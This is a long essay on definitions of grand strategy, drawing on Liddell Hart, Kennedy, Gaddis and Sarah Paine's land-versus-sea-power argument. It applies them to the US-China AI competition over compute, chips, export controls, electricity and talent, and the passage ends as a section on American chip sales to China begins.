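# Grand strategy and the AI competition between the United States and China

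## What grand strategy means and how to tell whether a state has one

Grand strategy is the direction of all a state's means, in peace and in war, towards long-term political ends. Those means, known as the instruments of national power, include armed force, diplomacy, trade, finance, law and technology policy. The idea grew out of military thought in the first half of the twentieth century, and scholars have since applied it to cases as different as the Persian Empire and the American campaign against AIDS in Africa. The competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence seems a natural case for it, because chips, electricity, export rules, alliances and armies all affect the outcome and no single ministry controls them. Scholars disagree about what grand strategy means, however, and whether the idea helps explain this competition depends on the definition.

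### The main definitions

The phrase "grand strategy" is fairly recent, and Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian author of *On War*, did not write about it. In the introduction to a book on American grand strategy, Nichols and Preston (2020) trace the shift toward grand strategy to two naval writers just before the First World War, Alfred Thayer Mahan and Julian Corbett, who brought economics and politics into the study of fleets. Use of the term in English rose steeply from 1936 and peaked in 1944.

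Most later definitions of grand strategy build on one by Basil Liddell Hart, a British soldier turned journalist and historian. In *Strategy* (1954), he wrote that the task of grand strategy is to direct all the resources of a nation, or of a group of allies, towards the political object of a war. Those resources included manpower, industry, the public's willingness to fight, and financial and moral pressure on the enemy. Sloan's *Introduction*, an opening chapter on strategic thought, uses this definition to distinguish strategy proper, which links armed force to policy, from grand strategy, which also includes other instruments. Liddell Hart added that a general need not look beyond the end of the war, but whoever directs grand strategy must do so and must avoid winning in a way that ruins the peace.

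Paul Kennedy, whom Roland (2018) identifies in *Article Review 93* as a Yale historian and protégé of Liddell Hart, tied grand strategy less closely to war. In *Grand Strategies in War and Peace* (1991), he wrote that its crux lies in policy, in whether a nation's leaders can combine military and non-military means to protect and improve its long-term interests, in peacetime as much as in wartime. MacDougall (2018), in *On Grand Strategy (Book Review)*, quotes him as putting the time scale at decades or even centuries. Kennedy's definition makes the term usable for a competition without armed conflict.

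In a definition that MacDougall quotes from *On Grand Strategy*, Kennedy's colleague John Lewis Gaddis describes grand strategy as fitting aspirations, which may be unlimited, to capabilities, which are always limited. Buchanan (2018), in *Review of John Lewis Gaddis, On Grand Strategy*, found this thin, little more than advice against attempting more than one can manage. I think his best argument against it is that a state's means can grow, and its ambitions grow with them. Napoleon could contemplate invading Russia only because the French Revolution had made possible an army of nearly 700,000, and Franklin Roosevelt matched ends to means much more easily while the American economy was expanding fast.

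Barry Posen, a political scientist, calls grand strategy a state's theory of how to "cause" its own security. Stephen Walt says such a theory contains predictions that if the state does A, B and C, then X, Y and Z will follow. Under their definitions, a grand strategy can turn out to be wrong. A reader can ask why A should lead to X and later check whether it did. Strategists also use the term "theory of victory" for an account of what success would be and why the chosen actions should achieve it.

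Sarah Paine, a historian at the US Naval War College, defines grand strategy as the integration of all relevant instruments of national power in pursuit of national objectives. She gave this definition in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Sarah C. M. Paine — Why dictators keep making the same fatal mistake*. Her example is the cabinet, where each seat represents an instrument, and she says a president who tried to run foreign policy without those people would soon be in trouble. Unlike Gaddis, who emphasizes proportion, she emphasizes coordination.

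Robert Art uses "grand strategy" more narrowly, limiting it to a nation's goals and the best use of its military power to reach them (cited in Milevski, 2012, *The Mythology of Grand Strategy*). That definition would exclude most of the AI competition.

### What grand strategy is not

Military strategy is narrower than grand strategy. In *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, Betts (2000) defines strategy as a plan for using military means to achieve political ends. Military strategy covers where to land an army, for example, but not how many workers the army may take from the factories, which is a question of grand strategy. Foreign policy covers all dealings with other states, even trivial ones, but not the taxes, schools and industry that support them. Hal Brands, whom Nichols and Preston quote, describes grand strategy as the logic that structures foreign policy. A government can therefore have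 an active foreign policy without a grand strategy.

A state can also have a list of goals without a plan for reaching them. In early March 2003, American commanders told Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that their forces would occupy Baghdad within weeks. The next day, as Nichols and Preston recount, his under secretary Douglas Feith presented the aims of the war to the National Security Council: an intact Iraq, a better life for Iraqis, foreign support for the invasion and the rebuilding, and democratic institutions that would serve as a model for the region. The military plan dealt with defeating the Iraqi army, but nobody had worked out how that defeat would achieve these aims. Nearly four years later, the United States had achieved only one of them, Iraq's territorial integrity, which Iraq already had before the invasion.

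In 2007 the administration sent 30,000 more troops to Iraq and sought the support of Sunni fighters, after Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, had brought order to months of planning. The "Surge" stabilised the war, but even with good coordination, the available means could not achieve the aims of 2003. Nichols and Preston contrast both episodes with the AIDS programme that the same president's advisers began planning in 2002, which was ambitious but had a realistic plan.

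### Kennedy on wealth and overstretch

In his better-known book, *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), Kennedy asked where a state's means come from. He followed the great powers from about 1500 and argued that military power, over the long run, follows relative economic strength. Wealth pays for armies and fleets, which help to protect that wealth. Economies grow at different speeds because new techniques and forms of organisation favour one country over another, so a country can grow richer every year and still lose ground to a rival that grows faster.

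Military weight also lags behind economic change. A rising power may take decades to turn industrial growth into influence, while a power in relative decline still has commitments it made when it was richer. Kennedy called the result overstretch, meaning that a state's commitments exceed the economic and military strength available to meet them. Overstretch tends to get worse because the declining power spends more on defence to hold what it has, which crowds out investment, and slower growth then makes the commitments even harder to afford. Kennedy's cases included Habsburg Spain, which fought on several fronts with borrowed money, and Britain around 1900.

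Kennedy warned that the United States of the 1980s was running the same risk. But over the next decade the American economy pulled ahead, while Japan stagnated and the Soviet Union, which spent a far larger share of its output on arms, collapsed. The Soviet collapse fits his thesis well enough, but he did not specify when a burden becomes too heavy, so the thesis is better for understanding constraints over generations than for forecasting the next ten years.

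MacDougall also lists the political scientist Samuel Huntington's remedies for overstretch: redefine the state's interests, reduce threats through diplomacy, get more from allies, raise more resources, replace expensive forms of power with cheaper ones, or use existing forces better. Huntington's example was Britain, whose alliance with Japan in 1902 and settlements with France and Russia soon after allowed it to concentrate its navy nearer home.

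Peter Trubowitz, who reviewed Gaddis's book alongside Buchanan, warned of the opposite error, "underreach", in which a power fails to take on what it could safely manage. In 2018 he thought this was the greater danger for the United States.

### Xerxes and the two Japans

Gaddis opens with Xerxes, the Persian king who crossed from Asia into Europe in 480 BCE to conquer Greece. The Strategist's *From the bookshelf* recounts how his uncle Artabanus saw the dangers and counselled restraint. In the Greek historian Herodotus's account, Artabanus warned that the land and the sea were the real enemies, because no harbour could shelter so large a fleet from a storm and the army would outrun its food. Trubowitz similarly argues that Xerxes had plenty of fighting power but lost because his forces did not carry enough food or water and the Greeks would not supply them.

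Gaddis concludes that Xerxes never matched his ends to his means. But Prospect's *How to achieve long-term goals?* quotes him as finding both Xerxes and his uncle right, because a leader who tries to foresee everything may accomplish nothing, and one who prepares for too little will run into some of what he ignored. The story illustrates Gaddis's point but is weak evidence for it, since it comes from a Greek who wrote decades later and wildly inflated the size of the Persian army.

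Paine's example is better documented. She contrasts the Japan of the Meiji Restoration, the rebuilding of the state that began in 1868, with the Japan that fought the Second World War. Meiji leaders used finance, diplomacy and armed force to serve one limited aim. They built schools and railways, adopted a modern legal code, raised a conscript army, and allied with Britain in 1902. When they went to war with Russia in 1904, the banker Takahashi Korekiyo raised loans for it in London and New York, and in 1905 the government asked the American president to mediate before it ran out of money and soldiers.

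From 1931, when Japan began its war in China, the armed forces increasingly set policy on their own. Officers assassinated civilian leaders, Paine told Patel, and the military ignored a finance minister who said the country could not afford its plans. In February 1936, rebel officers killed Takahashi, who had resisted the army's budgets as finance minister in the mid-1930s. By the end of the war, on Paine's figures, Japan had an economy about a tenth the size of America's, produced roughly a thirteenth as much coal or steel, and had no oil of its own.

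This contrast is slightly overstated, because the Meiji constitution of 1889 already left the military chiefs answerable to the emperor and largely outside the cabinet's control. A small circle of elder statesmen personally kept the military and civilian government working together, and no institution took over that role when they died. MacDougall quotes Henry Kissinger making a similar point about Bismarck's Germany, that a system that needs a great man in every generation is unlikely to keep getting one.

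### Do states have strategies, or only factions?

At the start of their interview, Patel asked Paine why we should talk about the strategy of Japan at all, when a country's decisions are made by individuals who have careers, rivals and factions to think about. He noted that the branches of the American military competed over budgets and access to nuclear weapons after 1945, and suggested that a similar rivalry might explain why Japan invaded China instead of pursuing a strategy at sea.

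Paine answered that the factions are arguing about what the strategy should be. She had seen in Dwight Eisenhower's archives that, as president, he called in everyone with a stake in a decision, had them recommend courses of action and attack one another's proposals, and then chose one or combined several. In her view, democracies make strategy through disagreement, while dictators who suppress it commit further to their mistakes.

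Her reply shows that factions and strategy can coexist, but not that they usually do. Eisenhower, who had commanded the Allied armies in Europe, was unusually good at running such a process, and the agencies that carry out a decision made at the top can still undermine it. Both of them can use Patel's Japanese case, because factions explain what Japan did and also why it had no workable grand strategy. "Grand strategy" then describes a standard that governments may or may not meet.

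Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, doubts that states often meet this standard. In a 2000 article, he answered ten critiques of the practicability of strategy, but still thought the chances of carrying out a particular strategy successfully were weak at best, though it could work in some scenarios. In a 2019 article on grand strategy, which White (2020) discusses in *What Makes Strategy Grand?*, Betts argued that actual policy is too messy to come from a coherent advance plan and that grand strategy does not drive what governments do.

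Much of this disagreement depends on what kind of thing a grand strategy is. In *Beyond the buzzword*, Silove (2018) found that scholars use the term for three concepts. A grand plan is a deliberate, detailed scheme, usually written down, such as NSC 68, the Truman administration's 1950 paper on the Soviet threat. A grand principle is an organising idea, such as containment, that a plan can put into practice. Grand behaviour is a sustained pattern in what a state does, whether or not anyone planned it.

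Betts's point about messy policy counts most against grand plans, since a principle can survive much of the mess and a pattern may emerge from it. But the same behaviour can have several causes, as Roland points out in his review of Silove, so an observer who sees a pattern cannot be sure that a principle produced it. He adds that historians who go looking for grand strategies invariably find them. The danger of inferring a principle that isn't there is considerable with a secretive government, because outsiders have little except its behaviour to go on.

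### Three tests

A usable standard needs to catch wish lists and accidental patterns without demanding a perfect plan. Three questions do most of that work.

One test of whether a state has a grand strategy is whether it has stated its ends. They should be specific enough that someone could tell whether the state had reached them, and ranked so that officials know what to give up. Roland suspects that America's published National Security Strategies disappoint because no administration will rank its goals in public. But a state may have a grand strategy without stating its ends. Gaddis counts Roosevelt among the greatest strategists while admitting that he shared what he saw with no one. When a government keeps its ends private, observers have to infer them from its conduct, and even a confident inference may be wrong.

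Kennedy's work suggests judging whether a state's means are sufficient by comparing them with a rival's over the whole period that its ends require. Buchanan's objection to Gaddis suggests allowing for means that grow during that period.

One test of whether a state has a grand strategy is whether its instruments of power work toward the same goals. Signs that they don't include one ministry undoing another's work, or a single instrument, like the Japanese army, pushing the others aside.

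The answers can differ within one case. Xerxes had a clear end and undisputed command but lacked supplies. The planners of the Surge coordinated well but pursued goals they could not reach. According to Roland, Silove allows that an incoherent grand strategy may simply be a bad one. On that view, a state needs discernible ends to have a grand strategy at all, while inadequate means or quarrelling ministries make the strategy a poor one, and even a good one can fail because the rival has plans too.

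### Models, compute and the two countries in late 2026

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training the model on vast amounts of text, images or other data, using an automatic procedure that adjusts the numbers to improve the model's outputs. Leading models now write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

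Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. Training a leading model takes a great deal of compute, and so does serving millions of users. Some developers keep their models' weights private and sell access over the internet, while others publish the weights so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. The publisher of such an open-weight model cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

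As of December 2026, American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest publicly available models. Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, and their best models are some months behind the best American ones.

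## Sarah Paine's argument about land and sea powers, and how far it reaches AI

Paine's definition of grand strategy could apply to any country, but her account of what a state should use its instruments of power for is more specific and starts from the state's geography. She trained as a historian of Russia and China, then took a job at the US Naval War College, where she is now professor emerita. There she had to teach British and American naval strategy, and she told Patel in 2023 that she had known very little about it. She calls the contrast between these two subjects her biggest career takeaway. She has since developed it in a series of lectures on Patel's podcast and in *By Land or by Sea* (2025), an essay in Foreign Affairs.

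### From the map to the trading order

Paine defines a maritime power as a state that can defend itself mainly at sea, and a continental power as one that cannot. In *Sarah C. Paine*, an email interview with the economics blogger Noah Smith, she compares Britain with France. Invaders could reach Britain only by water. France also has a long ocean coast, but its border with Germany and the Low Countries is equally long, and armies have crossed it repeatedly. France therefore needs a large army whatever the size of its navy, which makes it a continental power.

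The need for an army shapes a continental power's domestic and foreign policy. A government that could lose the country in one campaign puts border security first, directs the economy towards supplying soldiers and keeps a large force at home, which Paine thinks pushes politics towards authoritarian rule. Abroad, it seeks safety by controlling territory. In *How Russia sabotaged China's rise*, Paine reduces the habits of continental empires to two main rules: avoid wars on two fronts, and allow no great power on the border. An empire that follows them takes on its neighbours one at a time, destabilises the rising ones, absorbs the failing ones and keeps buffer zones in between. This causes problems later, because the empire ends up surrounded by failing states, no neighbour trusts it for long, and it has no rule for when to stop expanding.

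Conquest also destroys much of what the conqueror wanted. Paine's example is Ukraine, where Russia ruined the businesses of the Donbas and most of Crimea's tourist trade while taking the two regions. She calls this negative-sum, meaning that the two sides together end up with less than they started with.

A maritime power, by contrast, can keep a small army, grow rich from commerce, and spend the money on a navy and on allies with armies of their own. Paine gives so much weight to the Dutch Republic and its jurist Hugo Grotius, a founder of international law, because trade goes better under common rules. Britain and the Netherlands did conquer huge territories. Paine argues that they wanted the products of those places, or bases on the way to them, so territory came second to trade, though the distinction would have meant little to the people who lived there.

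Paine argues that the maritime approach has been better for everybody since the Industrial Revolution, because economies can grow at compound rates and a state's power depends on its wealth. Nationalism also made conquered peoples more expensive to hold. After 1945 the victors set up institutions for trade and for settling disputes, which countries could join whatever their geography. The Korea Times columnist Lee (2026), summarising her essay, writes that China became rich only after it joined this order when the Cold War ended. However, China's growth had taken off a decade earlier, under Deng Xiaoping.

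Her prescription is that members of this order should protect it, shut out states that attack their neighbours, and wait. She calls the exclusion a "timeout", and would readmit a state that changed its conduct. The sanctions can work even if they leak, because small losses of growth compound. In *How Hitler almost starved Britain*, a lecture that the podcast released in September 2025, she guessed that taking a couple of percentage points off annual growth might lengthen an economy's doubling time from 25 years to 75. That was close, since an economy growing at 3 per cent doubles in about 23 years, and one growing at 1 per cent in about 70. If growth starts at 5 per cent, which is nearer to China's official rate, the same loss lengthens the doubling time only from 14 years to 23. After thirty years, however, the economy would be little more than half the size it would otherwise have reached.

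There is less evidence that geography shapes how states behave. Smith asked for data showing that maritime powers suffer fewer coups, and offered 1930s Japan, Cromwell's England, Suharto's Indonesia and the Athens of 411 BC as counterexamples. Paine said she had no such data and could only guess that the danger came from large armies in a capital. Japan is the hardest case for her, because its geography was the same when the Meiji leaders pursued limited aims as when their successors tried to conquer China. Patel later asked whether the best strategy depends on geography at all, since trade is better than a bloody war for a landlocked country too. She more or less agreed, and said she dwells on geography because most people don't think about it. This leaves the more modest claim that geography limits what a state can do in a war but doesn't determine what it will choose to do.

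### China and Mahan's six prerequisites

To show those limits, Paine takes six prerequisites for "playing the maritime game" from Alfred Thayer Mahan and scores China against them.

| Prerequisite | Paine on China |
|---|---|
| A moat, or insulation from attack | No: 20 neighbours, 13 by land and seven by sea |
| A dense internal transport network | Getting better |
| Reliable access to the open sea in wartime | No: narrow seas off its coast |
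| A dense coastal population | Yes |
| An economy driven by commerce | More so under Deng than under Xi Jinping, who favours cronies over private firms |
| A stable government that supports commerce and a navy | No: no regular, transparent transfers of power |

Most counts give China 14 neighbours by land, which only helps her case.

Access to the sea has the clearest military consequences. In the Second World War, Britain could blockade Germany because German ships had to leave through narrow waters. Germany could not blockade Britain's Atlantic coast, so it sent submarines to sink merchant ships on the open ocean, and the Allies responded with convoys. Paine thinks China would have Germany's problem. Around the South China Sea, China could most easily blockade Vietnam, Brunei and Cambodia, because the other countries there also have coasts elsewhere. But its neighbours might close those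 waters to Chinese ships with drones, submarines and artillery on shore. Ukraine, with hardly any navy, forced Russia to move its Black Sea base out of Sevastopol.

The rest of the scoring is too harsh. China trades more goods and builds more ships than any other country, and it has more high-speed railway than the rest of the world combined. Paine's last prerequisite is a government stable enough to fund a navy and support commerce, but she scores China on a different test, marking it down for its lack of regular transfers of power. The Communist Party has paid for shipyards and warships for decades without them. Smith pointed out to her that the United States has almost no civilian shipbuilding industry left. Arena Magazine's *Mahanian Mania* treats China as much more than a land empire that sea powers can contain, and suggests that it may be growing strong enough to deny the US Navy control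 of Chinese waters. Cheap drones and missiles that could trap Chinese ships in port could also keep American ships out of those waters.

Other critics doubt the value of sea power itself. Grygiel (2021), in *The Limits of Sea Power*, observes that the most significant clashes between great powers are happening on land, and counts among them the spread of Chinese influence along the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. The economist John Quiggin (2024) goes further in *The end of maritime power*, a reply to the Smith interview, and writes that the era of maritime dominance is over, mainly because ships are an old technology. That may be fair to warships, but it describes commerce poorly. Paine cites estimates that 90 per cent of goods arrive by sea and 99 per cent of digital traffic goes through submarine cables. China depends on those routes as much as anyone,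 so its trade gives it the means to build a fleet but also makes being cut off from them more damaging.

The United States also fits the comparison less neatly than it did. In November 2025, Foreign Affairs introduced an interview with Paine by reporting her concern that the country was starting to move away from the maritime strategies that had served it well. Two months earlier, she had told Patel that no coalition was forming around the Americans because they were "not playing nicely with allies". American geography has not changed, so leaders can evidently throw away a maritime power's advantages by choice.

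### Whether output or strategy won the war

In her lecture, Paine credits the Allied victory at sea largely to good strategy. Patel thought that factories explained it better. He said that German submarines sank 400,000 to 500,000 tons of British shipping in October 1940 alone, and that the campaign failed because the Americans eventually built ships faster than Germany could sink them. He put the combined GDP of the Axis at a quarter of the Allies'. He thought that codebreaking, radar or a German oil reserve might have changed how long the war lasted, but that only a different balance of output would have changed who won.

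Paine agreed that output was very important, and her own figures support this, since construction of merchant ships rose fourfold in one year and doubled in the next. But she also offered what she calls "the game of takeaway", removing one factor and asking whether the Battle of the Atlantic would have ended the same way. She thinks that removing any one of codebreaking, radar or close cooperation among the Allies would have changed the outcome. She said that people who insist on one cause are probably right that it mattered but are ignoring the others.

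The game can show that a factor was necessary, but not how much it mattered. Patel noticed this limit, since changing the outcome of a battle need not change who wins the war. Paine then argued that output matters less when a war has limited aims. Japan had a fraction of Russia's resources in 1904 and still won, because its aims were limited and Russia had troubles at home. She also wondered whether Germany could have forced Britain out of the war before the Americans arrived if it had bought submarines instead of a surface fleet, though she admitted she hadn't done the maths.

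I think a better reply to Patel is that the Allies' fourfold advantage was partly a product of strategy. In the autumn of 1940, Britain and its empire were fighting without the Soviet Union or the United States. They gained the Soviet Union as an ally because Hitler invaded it, and he then declared war on the United States. A coalition's total GDP depends on which countries belong to it, and diplomacy does much to determine that.

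This matters now because Patel believes that China, with its factories and shipyards, is in the position the United States held in 1942. Paine accepts much of this. In her lecture on Russia and China, she describes China's population and industrial base as each "a multiple of ours" and asks why anyone would want to take it on alone. When Smith asked whether China would outproduce the United States in a long war, she said that production was outside her expertise and sent him to someone who could also add up the capacity of all America's likely allies. Patel doubts that such a coalition would hold, since so many countries trade more with China than with the United States. Paine answered that it would not need to be complete, and that an attack on Taiwan would frighten China's neighbours into joining.

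### Advice for a second Cold War

Paine's model for a long contest without a war between the great powers is the Cold War. In *Why Russia Lost the Cold War*, she surveys rival explanations for the Soviet collapse without choosing one, including Ronald Reagan's arms build-up, the human rights clauses of the Helsinki Accords, China's quarrel with Moscow, revolt in Eastern Europe and falling oil prices. By her figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together had seven times the Soviet Union's output, yet the Soviets tried to match their weapons. The CIA thought this took up to 20 per cent of Soviet output, but later evidence put the share at 40 or 50 per cent at least. The Soviet Union also missed the computer revolution while American engineers were putting chips into missiles.

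Patel suggested that the diplomacy had mattered little and that capitalism would have outproduced communism whatever any president did. Paine replied that without protection for Western Europe and Japan there would have been nowhere to "play the liberal economic game". Both can be right, since alliances gave the capitalist economies, which were already richer, time to grow.

Paine believes that a second Cold War may have begun, and she wants the United States to repeat what worked in the last one by cooperating with allies, building institutions and improving laws. She also wants it to fund universities, because technology companies depend on the knowledge universities produce. She would try to keep Russia and China from both treating the United States as their primary enemy, which would push them together. Otherwise, she warns, the country could become a "cooperative adversary", her term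 for a state whose own mistakes help its rival. She sees an unpleasant resemblance between the United States and the late Soviet Union, which had aged leaders and lived off debt.

Most of this would be good advice against any rival, but waiting is harder to justify against China than it was against the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had a currency that foreigners could not exchange, and by Paine's account it boasted of leading the world in televisions because it made the heaviest ones. China exports to almost everyone and competes near the frontier in computing, the industry that the Soviets missed. Paine expects Xi's preference for control over growth to hold China back. It may, but the Soviet case is weak evidence that it will.

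### What Paine says about AI

Her remarks on AI are brief. At the end of the 2023 interview, Patel asked what his listeners, many of whom work in technology, should understand about history and strategy. Paine told them to consider whether the technologies they build favour dictatorships or democracies, and added, "I do not know the answer." She said she suspected, but did not know, that China was selling foreign rulers the means to monitor their populations alongside its Belt and Road projects.

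Patel brought up language models. He said that China had fallen behind on them because developers found it so hard to stop a model from generating any criticism of the Communist Party, and he asked whether such effects were difficult to predict. Paine agreed that they were, but she neither endorsed nor disputed his claim about China.

China's progress in AI has weakened the claim. Its best models are now only months behind America's, even though it still censors information at home. Censorship may create extra work for Chinese developers and lose them some foreign users, but it clearly has not kept them out of the competition. This does not mean that AI favours dictatorships, since a technology can flourish under both democracies and dictatorships and still make surveillance cheaper for one of them.

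Paine has said more about chips than about AI. She told Patel in 2025 that in a war over Taiwan, the island's chip foundry would probably be the first casualty, and China would have no chance of capturing it intact. When Smith asked what people in the technology industry could do to help, she talked about elections, investment in Central America and a free online news service, but did not mention AI.

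### Applying the argument to AI

Any fuller application of Paine's theory to AI is therefore an inference from her history, not her own position. Her case for allies carries over well, because the most advanced AI chips depend on factories in Taiwan, lithography machines from the Netherlands and memory from South Korea, and the United States cannot currently replace all of these by itself. If it alienated those partners, it would lose much of its ability to keep chips from a rival. Excluding a country from this trade works roughly as she describes, through the laws of cooperating states. Fleets play little part, because chips are light for their value and usually travel by air.

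Taiwan also partly fits her view of conquest. An invasion that destroyed the foundry would gain China no chips and would make the whole world poorer. But a negative-sum war can still improve one side's relative position. American AI companies rely heavily on Taiwanese chips, while export controls already keep many of the best ones from China. Losing the foundry might narrow the American lead even as both countries suffered. Paine counts such a war as a mistake because total wealth falls, but that may not deter a government that cares more about narrowing the gap with its rival.

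Her analogy does not extend to the models themselves. A blockade works because cargo has to pass through particular waters, but a trained model is a file. Anyone with a decent internet connection can download an open-weight model, a thief can carry a private one out on a few disks, and a competitor can train its own system to imitate another model's answers. Governments can make it harder for a rival to get the compute needed to train and run models on a large scale. They have no comparable way to keep a published model from crossing a border, since a single copy can be duplicated.

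Open-weight models also blur the two countries' roles in Paine's scheme. She associates maritime powers with wide exchange and with rules that others want to join. Chinese developers now give away many of the models that people elsewhere build on, while the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private. A country whose businesses run on free Chinese models has a reason to stay on good terms with China, which gains this advantage without seizing territory.

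The other difficulty is that exclusion, as Paine describes it, takes a percentage point or two off a rival's growth and produces its results over generations, while AI models improve substantially within a year. If the economic gains from AI arrive slowly, as those from electricity did, the difference in growth still compounds in favour of the richer coalition, and patience is a reasonable policy. But if a lead of a year or two could give one side a decisive military advantage, the contest might be over before exclusion had much effect.

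## Which sources of national power matter in AI, and whether governments coordinate them

How soon a lead in AI would matter depends on how the technology adds to a state's power. Daniels and Chang (2021) argue that a major technology changes which assets make a state powerful, and can even change what states compete for. *National Power After AI*, their paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, rejects the common picture of a race in which the side that adopts AI first gets slightly better aircraft, companies and armies.

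### CSET's evolutionary model

Daniels and Chang define power as a state's relative ability to get what it wants in international affairs, and they doubt that any single index can measure it. Japan, for instance, built a navy that could challenge America's despite having a far smaller economy. How useful an asset is depends on the contest and the rival.

They compare a widely used technology to a change in the environment, such as the start of an ice age. States enter the new conditions with their existing population, resources and institutions, some of which become more valuable and others less. States then adapt at different speeds, and their relative power shifts.

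A technology can create new elements of power. Railways made steel important, and the internal combustion engine did the same for oil. A technology can also change how much older elements matter. Oceans protected countries less once their rivals had modern navies, and even less after the invention of ballistic missiles. Finally, it can change states' intermediate goals. Before the Industrial Revolution, productivity hardly grew, so conquering land was one of the main ways to get richer. Afterwards, as Paine also argues, industry and trade offered a better route, and conquest became less attractive even though rulers wanted wealth and security as much as ever.

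For AI, the new elements of national power are data, skilled people, compute and organisations that can use them. An army with plenty of sensors still has to be organised to label and combine the data, check it for tampering, and test systems that engineers cannot easily interpret. Armed services often resist such changes. The US Air Force adopted intercontinental missiles only under direct pressure from Eisenhower. Among the older elements, Daniels and Chang expect population to matter less as machines take over routine mental work, and scientists and engineers to matter more. They suggest that AI might also change countries' goals. If it made propaganda effective enough, China might decide that persuasion was its best way to absorb Taiwan.

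The analysis has held up well on compute, which has since become the resource that the two governments fight over most openly. Its forecast about scientists looks less secure. Daniels and Chang expected AI to multiply the work of human researchers, which would favour countries that already had the best ones. But models that need little supervision may let a country use compute to make up for a shortage of scientists.

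### Whether data favours surveillance states

Daniels and Chang suggest that algorithms that need large amounts of data may help authoritarian states that already collect records on everyone, just as railways helped countries that already had the ingredients of steel. The Chinese government collects facial images, messages and even DNA, and Chinese companies use the data to build better tools, which let the government collect more. Automation also makes control cheaper. More than 1.5 per cent of East Germany's population worked for the secret police as employees or informers, whereas software can monitor additional citizens at little extra cost.

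Surveillance data does not appear to have given China the general advantage in AI that some people expected. Developers trained language models mostly on public text and computer code, and now also train them on problems whose answers a computer can check. Street-camera footage helps train systems to recognise faces but does little to improve a model that writes software. The strongest models come from American companies, which built them without data from state surveillance.

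The claim that AI makes repression cheaper has more support. Daniels and Chang cite CSET research finding that over 80 countries had adopted Chinese surveillance technology since 2008, although the number of adopters doesn't show how well the technology works. Cheaper repression may also keep a government in office without making the country stronger. Daniels and Chang think China's main long-term difficulty will be the harm caused by intellectual conformity.

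### Scharre, Ding and where to spend the money

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses almost the same list in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023): data, compute, talent and institutions. He doubts that China's huge population gives it a decisive lead in data, because developers need data suited to the task. He sees an American advantage in compute that the government can defend, because the United States and its allies control several steps in making advanced chips. In talent, the United States benefits from attracting foreigners, many of them Chinese. Institutions turn the other three into something soldiers and officials can use, and Scharre finds the Pentagon slow at this.

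The precedent for his view is the Second World War. At their peak, Allied factories produced over 3.5 times as many aircraft and tanks as Axis factories did, according to a CNAS essay in Foreign Affairs (2023).

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy, matters more than being first to invent it. AI, like electricity and computing, is a general-purpose technology. It keeps improving, has uses in many industries, and brings its full benefits only after businesses have reorganised around it. That reorganisation takes a long time, and the country that does it most widely gains most. In an interview with Stanford University's AI research institute, HAI, Ding noted that Xi Jinping has called AI the fourth industrial revolution. Ding said he had studied the earlier ones to see what he might learn about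 this one.

Ding tested his theory on three cases: Britain's rise in the first Industrial Revolution, the rise of the United States and Germany past Britain in the second, and Japan's challenge to the United States in information technology. During the second Industrial Revolution, Germany excelled in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools through many more industries because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. Japan later led in memory chips and consumer electronics, while American companies put computers to wider use. Ding concludes that the most important institutions are those that broaden the pool of people able to apply a technology.

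Ding's argument implies that a government with extra money for AI should spend much of it on technical colleges and on adoption by ordinary companies. Scharre would favour chip production, enforcement of export controls and faster military procurement. Daniels and Chang want shared compute, better management of military data, and an engineering discipline for AI that includes reliable ways to test it. All of them value skilled people, but Ding's strategy needs many competent ones, while the race to build the best models depends more on a small elite.

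They also differ on why keeping chips from China matters. If power comes from diffusion, delaying a rival's best model by some months achieves little unless the chip shortage also holds back ordinary users. The delay achieves more if the leading models have immediate military uses, because an intelligence agency could use one in a cyberattack without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it.

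In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (RAND, 2025), Mazarr and Agachi take a view closer to Ding's. They expect AI to separate strong states from weak ones through its use in thousands of business, government and military tasks, though perhaps more slowly than some enthusiasts claim. Kennedy's link between relative wealth and military power fits this view. AI may still spread faster than Ding's historical timetable suggests, because companies can use a new model over the internet on the day of its release, and a capable model can do some of the work they would once have had to train engineers to do.

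### What each country has

| Resource | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The leading chip designers and cloud companies, with access to the newest chips | Weaker domestic chips, plus American ones under licence, through smuggling or by renting abroad |
| Private investment in AI companies, 2024 | About $109 billion | About $9 billion |
| State funds | $39 billion for chip factories under a 2022 law | 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for chips from 2024, and 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) for AI from 2025 |
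| Electricity generated each year | A little over 4 trillion kilowatt-hours | About 10 trillion kilowatt-hours |
| Talent | Employs more of the top researchers than any other country | Educates more of them than any other country |

The investment figures, from Stanford University's AI Index, cover money going into private AI companies. They are a poor measure of total spending because they leave out what companies such as Microsoft and Alibaba spend on their own data centres. Electricity is China's clearest advantage. China can power new data centres more easily than the United States can, and it can run less efficient chips if it has enough of them.

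The shortage of chips is the main limit on this advantage, though leaks of restricted chips into China have eased the shortage. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that enough restricted Nvidia chips have reached China to use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. That would be about a million chips if each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment uses roughly one and a half kilowatts.

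Both countries rely on the same Taiwanese, Dutch and South Korean suppliers for advanced chips, and on Japanese companies for chemicals and machines that treat silicon wafers. Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. Export controls keep these suppliers' best equipment from China. China produces nearly all the world's newly refined gallium, a metal used in radar and power electronics, and refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into powerful magnets. It showed how it could retaliate when it banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024, a ban it suspended in November 2025.

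### American chips for China

One of the three tests of a grand strategy is whether a state's instruments of power work towards the same goals. American chip sales to China are a good case for applying this test because they affect trade, tax revenue, military power and relations with allies.

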